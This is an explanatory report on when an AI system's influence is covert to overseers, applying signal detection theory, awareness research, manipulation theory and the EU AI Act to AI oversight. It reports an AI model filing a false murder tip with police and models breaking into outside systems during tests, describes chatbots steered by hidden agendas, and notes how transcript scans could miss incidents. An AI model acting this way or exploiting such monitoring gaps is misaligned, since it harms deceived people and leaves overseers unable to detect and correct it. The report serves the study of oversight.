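# Defining and measuring when an AI system's influence is covert to human overseers

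## What does it mean to call an AI system's influence covert?

AI systems influence what people believe, choose and approve. This influence is covert when the people who ought to notice it do not. This matters most for human oversight, in which people check what an AI system does and step in when it goes wrong, because they cannot respond to something they have missed. However, it is hard to define what counts as noticing. Psychologists have disputed for decades what it takes to be unaware of something, and the same dispute arises whenever someone claims that an AI system swayed people without their knowledge. Measurement can settle much of it, but only once it is clear who should have noticed what.

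At 11:27 p.m. on July 18, 2026, Anthropic's language model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website that collects tips about unsolved murders. Anthropic had set the model an automated exercise of inventing example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and then carrying them out. "I may have information regarding this case," the model wrote, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), and it claimed to recall a person near the scene who matched "the description". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) points out that the page contained no description of a perpetrator. The model left the name and contact fields blank.

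The tip ended up in spam, for reasons the police have not explained, and no investigator read it. Anthropic found it on September 28 during an internal review and told the police on October 7, according to the police account in The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The police, who had not known about the tip until then, found it in the website's records, according to the Associated Press story in Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Two days later, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which lists the submission of sensitive forms on real websites as one of four kinds of misbehaviour. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

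The tip sat in police records for more than two months, but Anthropic's review found it once the company looked. This makes it a poor example of an AI system escaping detection, because the delay reflects how much attention anyone was paying and is very weak evidence that the tip was hard to detect. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic has since built tools that blocked all the disclosed cases in tests. That also suggests such actions can be detected, though tools built in response to those cases were always likely to do well on them.

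A month earlier, Anthropic had published a second example. Its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, and the company had found three such incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search left out a set of transcripts containing a fourth break-in, from January. Staff found the set by chance in August while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluator. Anthropic then expanded the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, used a first-stage scan to pick out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and had Claude review those. This found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious.

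That last result is reassuring about incidents that resemble the known four, but less reassuring about others. An incident that left no web address or similar trace in its transcript would have dropped out at the first stage, and four known cases are very few for judging what a search misses. We can call something undetectable only if an observer looked where there was certainly something to find and still could not tell it was there.

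### Overseers and targets

Anthropic and the police both missed the Philadelphia tip. Anthropic was the overseer, the person or system responsible for checking an AI system's behaviour and stepping in when needed. The police were the target, the people whose belief, choice or approval the AI system influences. In this case, the tip might have influenced them if anyone had read it.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) write in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that oversight in this sense "does not arise incidentally" and that an organisation has to designate people, train them and give them the means to monitor and intervene. They separate a "task layer", where the AI system and its users do the work, from an "oversight layer", where others monitor that work. In their hospital example, an AI tool marks suspected bleeding on head scans. The radiologists and emergency doctors who act on its scores are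 in the task layer. A senior radiologist who audits the diagnoses and a safety officer who watches for drift in the tool's performance are in the oversight layer. Gaube and colleagues reserve the overseer's role for humans and treat monitoring software as their equipment. But in Anthropic's large scan, software did nearly all of the reading, so it makes sense to count automatic monitors as overseers too.

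Influence can be hidden from users but visible to overseers, or the reverse. If a retailer instructs its shopping assistant to favour one brand, the customer sees friendly advice, while an auditor who can read the instructions sees the bias. Conversely, a user may keenly feel a chatbot's use of guilt over forty messages, while a monitor that samples single messages flags none of them. One party's failure to notice influence is therefore no evidence that the other would miss it.

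Oversight is awkward when the overseer is also the target of the influence. As an example of real-time oversight, Gaube and colleagues mention a radiologist who corrects errors in an AI-generated report about a patient. The radiologist checks the report while using it to form a view of the patient. If the wording skews that view, it also skews the check. An engineer who approves a code change based on the coding agent's own summary is in much the same position, whereas a separate auditor can judge at least somewhat independently.

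### Four things a person can miss

Even with the observer fixed, "they did not notice" can mean several things.

The most basic thing that can be hidden is that an AI is involved at all. The Philadelphia police did not know this, and it is what they objected to most. In a statement quoted by The Straits Times, they complained that the AI system presented its invention "as though it came from a person with knowledge of a homicide". A detective who had read the tip might well have dismissed it as worthless without suspecting that it came from an AI. In an ordinary chat window, by contrast, everyone knows they are talking to an AI.

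People talking to a chatbot can miss steering, meaning influence towards an outcome they were not told about. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, built an interface that labels manipulative messages as they arrive, and first tried it on 12 volunteers who sought advice from a chatbot with a hidden agenda. The volunteers were targets of the influence, not overseers. One did not recognise the technique but apparently noticed the push, describing a feeling that the chatbot was "trying to push me, but I didn't know how". This remark came after the interface had labelled the messages, so it is weak evidence of what the volunteer would have noticed alone. The chatbot was often blatant enough that volunteers saw through it without help, so Smith and colleagues made it subtler for their main experiment. How covert the influence was in that experiment was therefore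 partly the experimenters' choice, which matters when interpreting any study's report that people did or did not notice.

A third thing a person can miss is that the steering worked on them. A shopper can recognise a sales pitch and buy the product anyway, convinced that the pitch made no difference. She can't check, because she can't observe what she would have bought without it. Researchers can estimate the pitch's average effect by comparing people who received it with people who did not. An overseer who has spotted a slant in an AI system's report and believes they have corrected for it has the same problem as the shopper, because they can't observe what they would have concluded without the slant.

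Finally, an AI system's influence can be covert because its objective is hidden. Smith and colleagues define an AI system as manipulating users when it covertly moves what they believe, feel or decide towards "an objective that is hidden from the user". Their interface therefore shows the tactic and the incentive behind it separately. A reader who learns that a message is flattery still doesn't know whether the chatbot is trying to make a sale or just prolong the conversation. An overseer usually needs to know the objective before deciding what to do, since flattery meant to get a risky permission approved calls for a different response than flattery meant to prolong a conversation.

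### Must manipulation be hidden?

Philosophers have debated the related question of whether influence must be hidden to count as manipulation. *Online Manipulation* (2019), by Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, argues that it must. It defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decision-making by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. The paper contrasts this with persuasion, which offers reasons the other person can weigh, and with coercion, which takes away the acceptable alternatives, generally with the victim's knowledge. People who are persuaded or coerced understand what is being done to them and can respond to it. Manipulation bypasses that understanding, since a person who notices the trick can take it into account when deciding.

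In *(Online) Manipulation: Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless* (2022), Michael Klenk argues that manipulation need not be hidden. Guilt trips are the standard counterexample to the hidden-influence view. When a mother sighs that she will manage Christmas alone, her son may know exactly what she is doing and still book the train ticket. Klenk argues that manipulation is wrong because the manipulator picks whatever means will work, without caring whether they show the other person any good reasons. On his account, influence can be manipulative whether or not the target notices it.

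A defender of the hidden view can reply that something is still hidden from the son, perhaps how strongly the sigh affects him. That may be right. But if hiding any one of the four things above is enough, nearly all influence is hidden in some respect, so the requirement excludes little. If the steering itself must be hidden, the guilt trip is still a counterexample.

The definition of manipulation affects what disclosure can achieve. If concealment is what makes influence manipulative, disclosing the influence should stop it from being manipulative. On Klenk's account, however, a guilt trip is still manipulative even when it is fully labelled as one. Smith and colleagues, reviewing earlier research, note that disclosure alone does not reliably protect people, and that some people recognise manipulation without changing their behaviour. This does not refute the definition offered by Susser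 and colleagues, but it does count against assuming that people who are aware of manipulation are protected from it.

The most useful position for measurement is in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), by Micah Carroll, Alan Chan, Hal Ashton and David Krueger. The paper treats covertness as a matter of degree and as one of four dimensions, alongside the system's incentives, its intent and the harm done. An influence can therefore be highly covert without being intended. The Philadelphia tip may be an example. According to Anthropic, as quoted in Bot Mutiny, the model was only "producing example content" and was not trying to mislead anyone, though the company adds that its assessment may change. One can ask how well the police or Anthropic could have detected the tip even if the model's intent and the rest of the philosophical dispute remain unsettled.

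### What EU law requires

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, in force since February 2025, bans AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only if the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and it must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

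Only the subliminal part of the ban depends on people being unaware of the technique. A recital, one of the explanatory passages that precede the articles, extends the manipulative part to techniques that people are aware of but cannot control or resist. The Act's treatment of manipulation is closer to Klenk's account than to that of Susser and colleagues.

The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, which do not bind the courts, describe subliminal techniques as ones that work beyond the threshold of conscious awareness. One example is an image flashed during a video too quickly for the conscious mind to register. Neither the guidelines nor the Act gives a way to find that threshold, and psychologists have two candidates for it. One is the level at which people report seeing nothing, and the other is the lower level at which they cannot beat chance even when made to guess. A flash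 between the two levels would be subliminal by the first test but not by the second. The example also fits chatbots badly, because every word of a chatbot's reply is visible and the reader misses only the purpose behind the words. Most such cases will have to be treated as "manipulative or deceptive" techniques, for which awareness is not decisive.

Article 5 protects targets, while Article 14 deals with overseers. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively while those systems are in use. Gaube and colleagues read this requirement as a way to reduce the risks that remain after technical safeguards. Providers must enable overseers to understand a system's capacities and limits, watch for anomalies, and disregard its output or stop it. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of their own tendency to rely too much on the output, known as automation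 bias. This is the closest the Act comes to treating an overseer as a target. But it doesn't specify how many anomalies an overseer should catch or how to check whether an overseer has remained aware.

The Act as adopted in 2024 set August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk duties, including Article 14. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying that date to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The proposal did not change Article 14's wording, so it did not supply the missing test.

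### What a claim of covertness has to specify

Anyone who says that an AI system's influence was covert should therefore specify who the observer was and what that observer could see. A police clerk with a web form and an Anthropic engineer with the full transcript are different observers, even when they read the same sentence. They should also specify what the observer failed to notice, whether that was the AI's presence, its steering, its effect on the observer, or its goal.

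The third detail is the test, which people most often leave out. Checking whether anyone complained is a weak test, and the Philadelphia tip would have passed it for as long as nobody opened the spam. Asking people afterwards whether anything seemed off is better, but their answers depend on both their sensitivity, which is how well they can tell steered conversations from clean ones, and their criterion, which is how much evidence they want before they speak up. An overseer who reports nothing may have noticed nothing, or may have had a suspicion and judged it too weak to mention.

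## How does signal detection theory measure noticing?

Signal detection theory is the standard method for telling whether a silent overseer noticed nothing or was reluctant to speak up. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, traces its central idea to the nineteenth-century scientist Gustav Fechner, who wanted to explain why people holding two nearly equal weights sometimes pick the wrong one as heavier. He proposed that the nervous system is noisy. The same weight feels a little heavier on one lift than on the next, so the lighter weight sometimes does feel heavier, and the person who says so isn't guessing. In the 1950s, engineers studying radio receivers and psychologists studying perception turned this idea into a general theory of how well an observer, human or machine, detects a signal.

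### Evidence and a cut-off

An overseer might read transcripts from a shopping assistant that sometimes steers customers towards one brand. Each transcript arouses some degree of suspicion. Even a clean transcript can do so, because an honest assistant may praise a brand that happens to be good, while a skilfully steered transcript may arouse hardly any. The suspicion levels therefore form two overlapping bell curves on a graph, with the curve for steered transcripts further up the scale than the curve for clean ones.

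The overseer has to decide how much suspicion is enough to flag a transcript. Flagging a steered transcript is a hit, and letting it through is a miss. Flagging a clean transcript is a false alarm, and letting it through is a correct rejection. The hit rate, H, and the false-alarm rate, F, are enough to describe all four outcomes, because the miss rate is 1 − H and the correct-rejection rate is 1 − F.

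A stricter cut-off reduces both false alarms and hits. Hits can rise while false alarms fall only if the curves move apart, for instance because the overseer gets fuller transcripts or the steering becomes cruder. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves. The criterion, c, is the distance from the midpoint between the peaks to the cut-off, and it is positive when the cut-off is on the stricter side of the midpoint. Both are expressed in standard deviations, the usual measure of a bell curve's width.

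Nobody can observe the curves directly, but H and F show where they lie. Finding their positions takes a function called z, available in any spreadsheet, which turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve. Half of a bell curve lies below its average, so z(50%) is 0. About 84% lies below a point one standard deviation above the average, so z(84%) is 1, and by symmetry z(16%) is −1.

Suppose the overseer flags 16% of clean transcripts. Then 16% of the clean curve lies above the cut-off, which puts the cut-off one standard deviation above the clean average. In general its distance above the clean average is −z(F), and its distance above the steered average is −z(H). The difference between these two distances is the gap between the curves, and their average is the distance from the midpoint to the cut-off:

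d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

### Three reviewers

Suppose three reviewers each read the same 100 steered and 100 clean episodes.

| Reviewer | Steered episodes flagged | Clean episodes flagged | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 69 | 31 | 69% | 1 | 0 |
| B | 31 | 7 | 62% | 1 | 1 |
| C | 69 | 69 | 50% | 0 | −0.5 |

For reviewer A, z(69%) is about 0.5 and z(31%) is about −0.5, so d′, the difference between them, is 1 and c is 0. For reviewer B, the two values are about −0.5 and −1.5, so d′ is again 1, but c is 1 instead of 0.

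B can tell steered episodes from clean ones as well as A can, even though B catches fewer than half as many steered episodes. If B started flagging at a lower level of suspicion, B's results would match A's, including the 24 extra false alarms. C catches as many steered episodes as A but can't tell them from clean ones, and flagging 69% of episodes at random would produce the same results.

The formulas don't work if a reviewer flags none of the clean episodes or all of the steered ones, because z has no finite value at 0% or 100%. Wixted recommends counting half an error where there were none, reasoning that a longer test would probably have produced one.

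### What simpler measures hide

Accuracy, the share of episodes an observer judges correctly, mixes sensitivity with the criterion. In Wixted's example, one person correctly recognises 84% of the faces seen earlier and wrongly "recognises" 16% of new ones, while another scores 98% and 50%. Their accuracy is 84% and 74%, yet both have a d′ of 2. Accuracy also depends on the base rate. If only 1 episode in 100 were steered, reviewer A's accuracy would stay at 69% while B's would rise to about 92%, and someone who never flagged anything would score 99%.

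Equal accuracy can also hide a difference in response bias. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme, some of them with advice from an AI system that was right 70% of the time. The participants were neither appointed overseers nor targets of hidden steering. Accuracy and d′ did not differ significantly between the groups. But c was 0.19 to 0.34 lower among people who received the AI system's recommendations than among people who worked without AI, so they needed less evidence before saying a theme was present. Each phase had ten puzzles, so the study could easily have missed a modest difference in d′.

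The hit rate alone is a worse measure than accuracy, because an observer can get a perfect score by flagging everything. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested five language models as overseers. Each model checked restaurant recommendations that were either correct or broke one of the customer's requirements, and it could always see the customer reviews that exposed the error. The researchers varied how thoroughly the recommending assistant described its checking. On average, the overseers caught between 99.3% and 100% of the errors, however long the description. But one overseer's false-alarm rate rose from 58% to 96% as the descriptions grew more elaborate. It ended up rejecting almost every recommendation, though its hit rate alone would have made it look nearly perfect.

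Chen and colleagues interpret this as a shift in the criterion with no loss of sensitivity. They may be right, but their data cannot establish it. If this overseer started with a hit rate of 99.3%, its miss rate would have had to fall from 7 in 1,000 to about 1 in 32,000 to keep d′ constant while false alarms rose that far (this report's own calculation). Each model judged 57 flawed recommendations per condition, far too few to distinguish those rates. When a task is so easy that nobody misses anything, d′ and c are hard to separate.

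Similar doubts apply to people. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants oversaw an AI agent whose work sometimes contained a silent defect, one with no visible sign of failure. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The visible failure may have sharpened their ability to spot defects, or it may have made them suspicious of everything for a while, and hit rates can't distinguish the two. Participants were also often highly confident after missing a defect, so their confidence wasn't a reliable guide either.

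Waiting for people to complain measures only a hit rate, with an unknown and probably very strict cut-off for reporting. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 doctors and final-year medical students to classify heart sounds with the help of an AI system, so they were both its users and the check on it. The system got steadily worse, until it was wrong about all of the last ten recordings. Afterwards, 6 participants mentioned the decline without prompting, and 18 reported it when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system. The evidence was the same both times, so the direct question must have loosened the cut-off, reminded people of the decline or suggested it to them. Every participant's system got worse, so the false-alarm rate for this question is unknown and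 d′ cannot be calculated.

### The ROC curve

A hit rate and a false-alarm rate describe an overseer's performance at one cut-off. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows how the same overseer could perform at every possible cut-off. It plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate, from the corner where the overseer flags nothing to the corner where they flag everything. Reviewers A and B are at different points on the same curve, which bows above the diagonal. Reviewer C is on the diagonal, where the hit rate equals the false-alarm rate.

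The area under this curve measures sensitivity without depending on any one cut-off. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen steered episode arouses more suspicion than a randomly chosen clean one, so it is 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect discrimination. A d′ of 1 corresponds to an area of about 0.76, so A and B, shown one steered and one clean episode side by side, would each pick the steered one about three times in four.

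Researchers can draw the curve without retesting people under different instructions. They can ask for a rating from 1 ("definitely clean") to 6 ("definitely steered") and treat each rating as a possible cut-off. Counting only sixes as flags gives a strict point on the curve, counting fives and sixes gives a looser one, and so on.

The extra effort is worthwhile because the formulas for d′ and c assume that the two bell curves are equally wide. Steered episodes may well vary more than clean ones, since some steering is blatant and some barely perceptible. If the steered curve is one and a half times as wide as the clean one, an overseer who flags 63% of steered episodes and 31% of clean ones would have a calculated d′ of about 0.8. If the same overseer became stricter and flagged 25% of steered episodes and 2.3% of clean ones, the calculated d′ would rise to about 1.3, even though the overseer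 would be no better at telling the episodes apart.

The distributions may not be bell-shaped. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021), which applies signal detection theory to people who review online posts, warns that the theory misestimates reviewers' thresholds when the evidence has three peaks. Steering could produce three peaks if episodes fell into clean, subtle and blatant groups. Wixted recommends the area under the curve for practical work because it depends much less on the shape of the distributions.

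### Why β misleads when sensitivity is low

Some studies report a different measure of response bias, β, which *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines as a threshold likelihood ratio. An overseer starts to flag at a certain level of suspicion, and β is how many times as likely that level is in a steered episode as in a clean one. If the threshold is at the midpoint between the curves, that level is equally likely in both, so β is 1. Reviewer B, who waits for stronger evidence, has a β of about 2.7.

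When the curves are equally wide, β follows directly from the other two measures:

ln β = c × d′

Here ln is the natural logarithm, which is 0 when β is 1. Because the formula multiplies c by d′, β approaches 1 as d′ approaches zero, however reluctant the observer is. For example, an overseer with a c of 2 is very reluctant to flag episodes. Their β is about 55 if d′ is 2, but only about 1.2 if d′ is 0.1. The second value looks almost neutral, even though the overseer then flags only 2 or 3 episodes in 100. Reviewer C's β is exactly 1 despite flagging more than two-thirds of all episodes. β behaves this way because, when steered and clean episodes feel the same, any given level of suspicion is about equally likely to come from either.

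Cases where d′ is close to zero are especially important in research on covert influence. In these cases, c distinguishes overseers who are reluctant to report influence from those who report it readily, but β is nearly the same for both. β is still useful for calculating the best cut-off from the base rate and how serious each kind of error is.

### What moves sensitivity and what moves the criterion

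In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) apply signal detection theory to people who oversee AI systems. They argue that effective oversight depends on reliably detecting errors, and they count both inaccurate and unfair outputs as errors. They expect features of the task, the system and the person to affect both sensitivity and response bias (the readiness to report an error). Their paper presents a framework rather than an experiment, but experiments by others show how each kind of feature can matter.

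Jakob, Shechter and colleagues (2026), in *On Bias in Detecting Bias*, asked people to screen a company's pay-raise decisions, made by a panel of human supervisors, and flag any that might be biased. Participants perceived more discrimination when a decision denied someone a raise than when it granted one. Across three studies, harm had a small effect on sensitivity and a large one on response bias. If this carries over to AI oversight, people will need more evidence to flag steering that seems to do the user a favour than steering that visibly hurts someone.

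The design of the system can shift the criterion, as the AI recommendations did for Benk and Miller's participants. Benk and Miller also found that people who knew more about the task were more sensitive but did not set a different criterion. Recruiting experts as overseers may therefore improve discrimination without making overseers any readier to speak up.

A change in c does not necessarily mean a change in the overseer's willingness to report steering. Suppose an AI system's friendly manner makes all its writing, steered and clean alike, seem slightly more trustworthy. Both curves shift toward lower suspicion while the overseer's cut-off stays the same, so hits and false alarms fall together, just as they would if the overseer had become more reluctant to report. Jakob and colleagues note that signal detection theory counts such uniform shifts as response bias. An overseer made less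 suspicious by a friendly manner could therefore look the same in the data as one who is afraid to report, though the remedies would be quite different.

### When people dispute what counts as an error

Counting hits and false alarms requires knowing which episodes were really steered. Inaccuracy is often straightforward to establish. For example, a scan either shows bleeding or doesn't. Langer and colleagues point out that judging unfairness requires first choosing a standard. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, add that the various definitions of fairness cannot all be satisfied at once. A hiring tool might select equal shares of two groups but make more mistakes about one of them, so an overseer who flags it would be right by one definition and wrong by another.

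It is also unclear who chooses the accepted answer. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) imagine a hiring tool whose provider defines fairness as minimum selection rates for minority groups, and ask whether the employer's overseer would be bound by that definition. They also warn that the accepted answer may change over time.

Changing the standard for which episodes count as steered can change d′ even when the overseer's judgements stay the same. Suppose a new standard reclassifies 20 of reviewer A's 100 steered episodes as clean and 20 of the clean ones as steered, and that A had flagged these episodes at the same rates as the rest of their original groups. A's hit rate drops from 69% to about 61%, the false-alarm rate rises from 31% to about 39%, and d′ falls from 1 to about 0.6.

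Jakob and colleagues taught participants a rule for who deserved a raise, based on performance scores, before asking them to look for bias. They could then mark every answer right or wrong, but they measured only sensitivity to departures from that rule.

A similar problem arises with steering. If researchers create steered episodes by giving a chatbot a hidden agenda and labelling everything it writes as steered, some labels may be wrong. A chatbot told to promote a brand may write a reply with no promotion in it, and a chatbot without that instruction may favour the brand anyway because of its training. Both kinds of mislabelling tend to push the measured d′ towards zero, which makes the influence look more covert than it is.

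### Influence that comes in degrees

Even with an agreed standard, influence is rarely all or nothing. Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000) illustrate this with air traffic control in *Fuzzy Signal Detection Theory*. Under the American rule they use, two aircraft are in conflict when they come within 5 nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically of each other. Yet a controller may treat aircraft 8 miles apart as an urgent problem in busy airspace, and may not be concerned about aircraft 6 miles apart when both are cruising level.

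Fuzzy signal detection theory gives each event a value s between 0 and 1 for how much it is a signal, and each response a value r between 0 and 1 for how strongly the observer reported one. A single event can then be split among several outcomes. The hit portion is the smaller of s and r. Any excess of s over r is a miss, any excess of r over s is a false alarm, and the rest is a correct rejection. If an AI steers an episode to degree 0.7 and the overseer's suspicion is 0.4, the episode counts as 0.4 of a hit, 0.3 of a miss and 0.3 of a correct rejection. Adding up the portions over all episodes gives fuzzy hit and false-alarm rates, which the usual formulas turn into sensitivity and bias.

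The method needs a defensible way to assign s. Parasuraman and colleagues acknowledge that such assignments can seem arbitrary, but argue that this is less of a problem when s is based on a physical quantity, such as the distance between aircraft. There is no comparable measure of how much pressure a chatbot applies.

A more serious difficulty is that chance performance no longer gives a fuzzy d′ of zero. Suppose equal numbers of episodes are steered to degrees 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and an overseer who can't tell them apart answers 0.5 every time. The formulas give a hit rate of 70%, a false-alarm rate of 30% and a d′ of about 1, which matches reviewer A's even though this overseer's answers don't depend on the transcripts.

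To judge whether influence is covert, it is safer to sort the steered episodes into a few levels of strength and compare each level separately with the clean episodes. An overseer might have a d′ of 2 for strong steering, 0.7 for moderate steering and close to zero for the weakest. The levels still need a defensible ranking, but a d′ of zero again means that the overseer can't tell steered episodes from clean ones.

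## Is influence covert when overseers report nothing, or only when they cannot detect it?

An overseer who reports noticing nothing may still be able to tell steered episodes from clean ones to some degree. Of the two thresholds from the discussion of EU law, the steering is then covert by the subjective one, below which observers report noticing nothing, but not by the objective one, below which they can't beat chance even when made to guess. Psychologists have argued over which threshold to use since the nineteenth century, mostly through experiments with faint touches and briefly flashed words and pictures. Their results help to decide what "unaware" should mean, but they don't show how well anyone detects steering, because the participants were laboratory volunteers, neither overseers nor targets of an AI system.

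### Correct answers without confidence

In 1884 the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce and the psychologist Joseph Jastrow described tests they had run on themselves with a modified post-office scale that pressed against a fingertip. Depending on the colour of a playing card, one man either increased the pressure slightly and then reduced it, or did the reverse. The other man, who could not see the operator's movements, had to say which change had come first. He also rated his confidence from 0 to 3, where 0 meant that he had no preference and it "seemed nonsensical to answer at all".

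*On Small Differences in Sensation*, by Peirce and Jastrow, reported that these apparently nonsensical answers were right much more often than chance. Peirce gave a confidence of 0 in 706 trials and was right in 62% of them. Jastrow was right in 70% of 1,123 such trials, and in 67% of another 1,560 with smaller weights (this report's calculation from their error counts). If a confidence of 0 means unawareness, both men were responding to differences they were unaware of.

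Peirce and Jastrow were more cautious. They explained that a 0 meant only that the man noticed no feeling of preference when he attended to his feelings as closely as he conveniently could, not that he had none. Jastrow's standard for reporting a feeling also apparently shifted. When he moved on to smaller weights, his judgement improved, but the share of trials he rated 0 rose from 57% to 93%. The smaller differences between the weights must explain part of that rise. Peirce and Jastrow put his loss of confidence down to memory, because he no longer had the feel of the heaviest weight to compare with.

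In "On Small Differences of Sensation", Peirce and Jastrow concluded that the feeling of a difference has no threshold and disappears only when the difference does. They also suspected that people sense what others are thinking largely through "sensations so faint that we are not fairly aware of having them". An overseer's vague unease about an AI system's report might be a feeling of this kind.

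### The criterion problem

Psychologists ran variations on this experiment for decades. In one, people who saw only a blurred spot on a distant card could still guess better than chance which letter or digit it was. A 1960 critique by the psychologist Charles Eriksen changed the field, according to *New methods, old questions* (Jimenez, Prieto and colleagues, 2025). Eriksen argued that when people report seeing nothing, their answer may reflect how much evidence they want before they say "seen", rather than what they experienced.

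An overseer's silence is hard to interpret because they may have failed to detect the influence or been reluctant to report it, an ambiguity known as the criterion problem. Michel's *The Old and New Criterion Problems* gives two reasons to expect people to be especially reluctant when the evidence is faint. Experiments usually mix faint and strong stimuli, and people tend to judge them all by one standard, suited to stimuli of middling strength. People also often try to keep their false alarms at a fixed rate. Suppose an overseer tolerates false alarms on 5% of clean episodes. With a sensitivity (d′) of 2, they will catch 64% of steered episodes, and c, the measure of reluctance, will be about 0.6. If subtler steering cuts d′ to 0.5, they will catch only 13%, and c will rise to about 1.4. The overseer looks far more reluctant in the second case, even though they followed the same rule in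 both.

Michel thinks reports still have value despite this problem, because researchers can correct for the criterion or design tasks in which reluctance doesn't affect the answer. But when a strong unconscious effect looks too good to be true, he first suspects that people set a conservative criterion.

### Two thresholds for a flashed word

After Eriksen, researchers increasingly had people choose an answer instead of describing what they saw. Many used masking, in which a word appears for a few hundredths of a second before another pattern covers it. In the early 1980s, Anthony Marcel reported that people who could not judge whether a masked word had appeared could still say which of two other words was closer to it in meaning. However, Jimenez and colleagues point out that Marcel counted people as unaware if they scored below 60% on a test where chance was 50%. Cheesman and Merikle could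 not replicate his findings when they applied a stricter standard.

Cheesman and Merikle went on to distinguish the objective threshold from the subjective one. They flashed a masked colour word, such as "green", before a patch of colour that people had to name. A visible word speeds up the answer if it matches the patch and slows it down if it doesn't. In a 1984 study, they made the words harder to see until people did no better than chance at choosing which colour word had appeared. At that level the words had no effect on naming speed, but the effect grew steadily as people's choices became more accurate.

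Over a range of longer display times, people thought they were only guessing but chose correctly more often than chance, and the words did affect naming speed. Cheesman and Merikle placed the boundary of awareness at the top of this range, at the subjective threshold. Their 1986 study set this threshold at the display time where people reported seeing the word less than 55% of the time, and words shown more briefly still had an effect, according to Balsdon and Clifford's *Visual processing* (2018).

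Two arguments supported drawing the line at the subjective threshold. First, it ties awareness to people's own experience, which is what the word ordinarily means. Second, words above and below the threshold seemed to affect people differently. When most of the color words didn't match their color patches, people who could read the words came to expect a mismatch and named mismatched patches faster. Mismatched words below the threshold still slowed naming.

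Daniel Holender criticized this evidence in 1986. Cheesman and Merikle had measured the objective threshold trial by trial, but had measured the subjective one by asking people to judge their performance after a whole block of trials, so the timing of the question might explain part of the gap between the two thresholds. People might also have consciously seen a letter or two and guessed the rest. Holender also argued that the difference in how the words worked didn't prove much, because visible words also have different effects in different conditions.

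Kunimoto, Miller and Pashler later measured both thresholds trial by trial and found that they differed by only 2 to 4 milliseconds of display time. This supports Holender's point about timing, but the size of the gap is uncertain. According to *Consciousness Under the Spotlight* (Jimenez, Prieto and colleagues, 2024), Kunimoto and colleagues' measure was meant to be free of response bias, but later simulations showed that it depends heavily on where people set their criteria.

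Some defenders of unconscious perception then adopted a stricter test. They assumed that conscious perception builds up in steps, with people first detecting that something is there, then identifying it, then grasping its meaning. On that assumption, if people can't tell a word from a blank but its meaning still affects them, conscious perception can't explain the effect. These defenders counted 20 experiments with effects at this objective detection threshold. In 7 of them, the effect did not simply grow with visibility. It could appear when people detected nothing, vanish as they began to detect something, and return once they could identify the word. A single conscious process should produce only a steady increase, so they inferred that there was also an unconscious process, which conscious perception usually overrides.

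Sceptics such as Holender considered this the best method so far because it forces researchers to measure several thresholds, but they doubted the evidence. In the colour-naming experiments, the effect vanished when people could no longer identify the words and grew steadily above that level, as would be expected if only conscious perception were involved. The sceptics thought some of the odder patterns came from strategy, since some people do better by letting an answer pop into their heads and others by looking hard. They believed that what others called unconscious perception was ordinary perception under great uncertainty.

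### Can a correct guess be unconscious?

The objective test has its own weakness, because any performance above chance counts as a sign of awareness. If unconscious perception exists, it could help people guess correctly, and the test would then wrongly classify them as aware. Micher, Mazenko and Lamy (2024), in *Unconscious Processing Contaminates Objective Measures of Conscious Perception*, illustrate the danger with a blindfold, which would certainly reduce people's performance to chance but would also prevent any unconscious perception.

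Micher and colleagues flashed masked animal names at 40 students, who had to say whether each animal was larger or smaller than a shoebox. When the students reported seeing nothing of the word, they still answered correctly 58% of the time. To test whether the students had half-seen some of these words without reporting it, Micher and colleagues looked at how the hidden word affected the students' speed in classifying a second, visible animal name. Words that the students clearly saw affected both quicker and slower responses, while words they reported not seeing affected only the quicker ones. The researchers argue that the "unseen" words should have affected the slower responses too if the students had really seen them, and conclude that unconscious processing produced the 58%.

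Jimenez and colleagues offer another explanation in their 2025 review. The "unseen" words might have left a weaker conscious trace, perhaps because attention had lapsed, which might affect only quick responses. The experiment makes unconscious guessing more plausible but doesn't rule out the sceptic's view.

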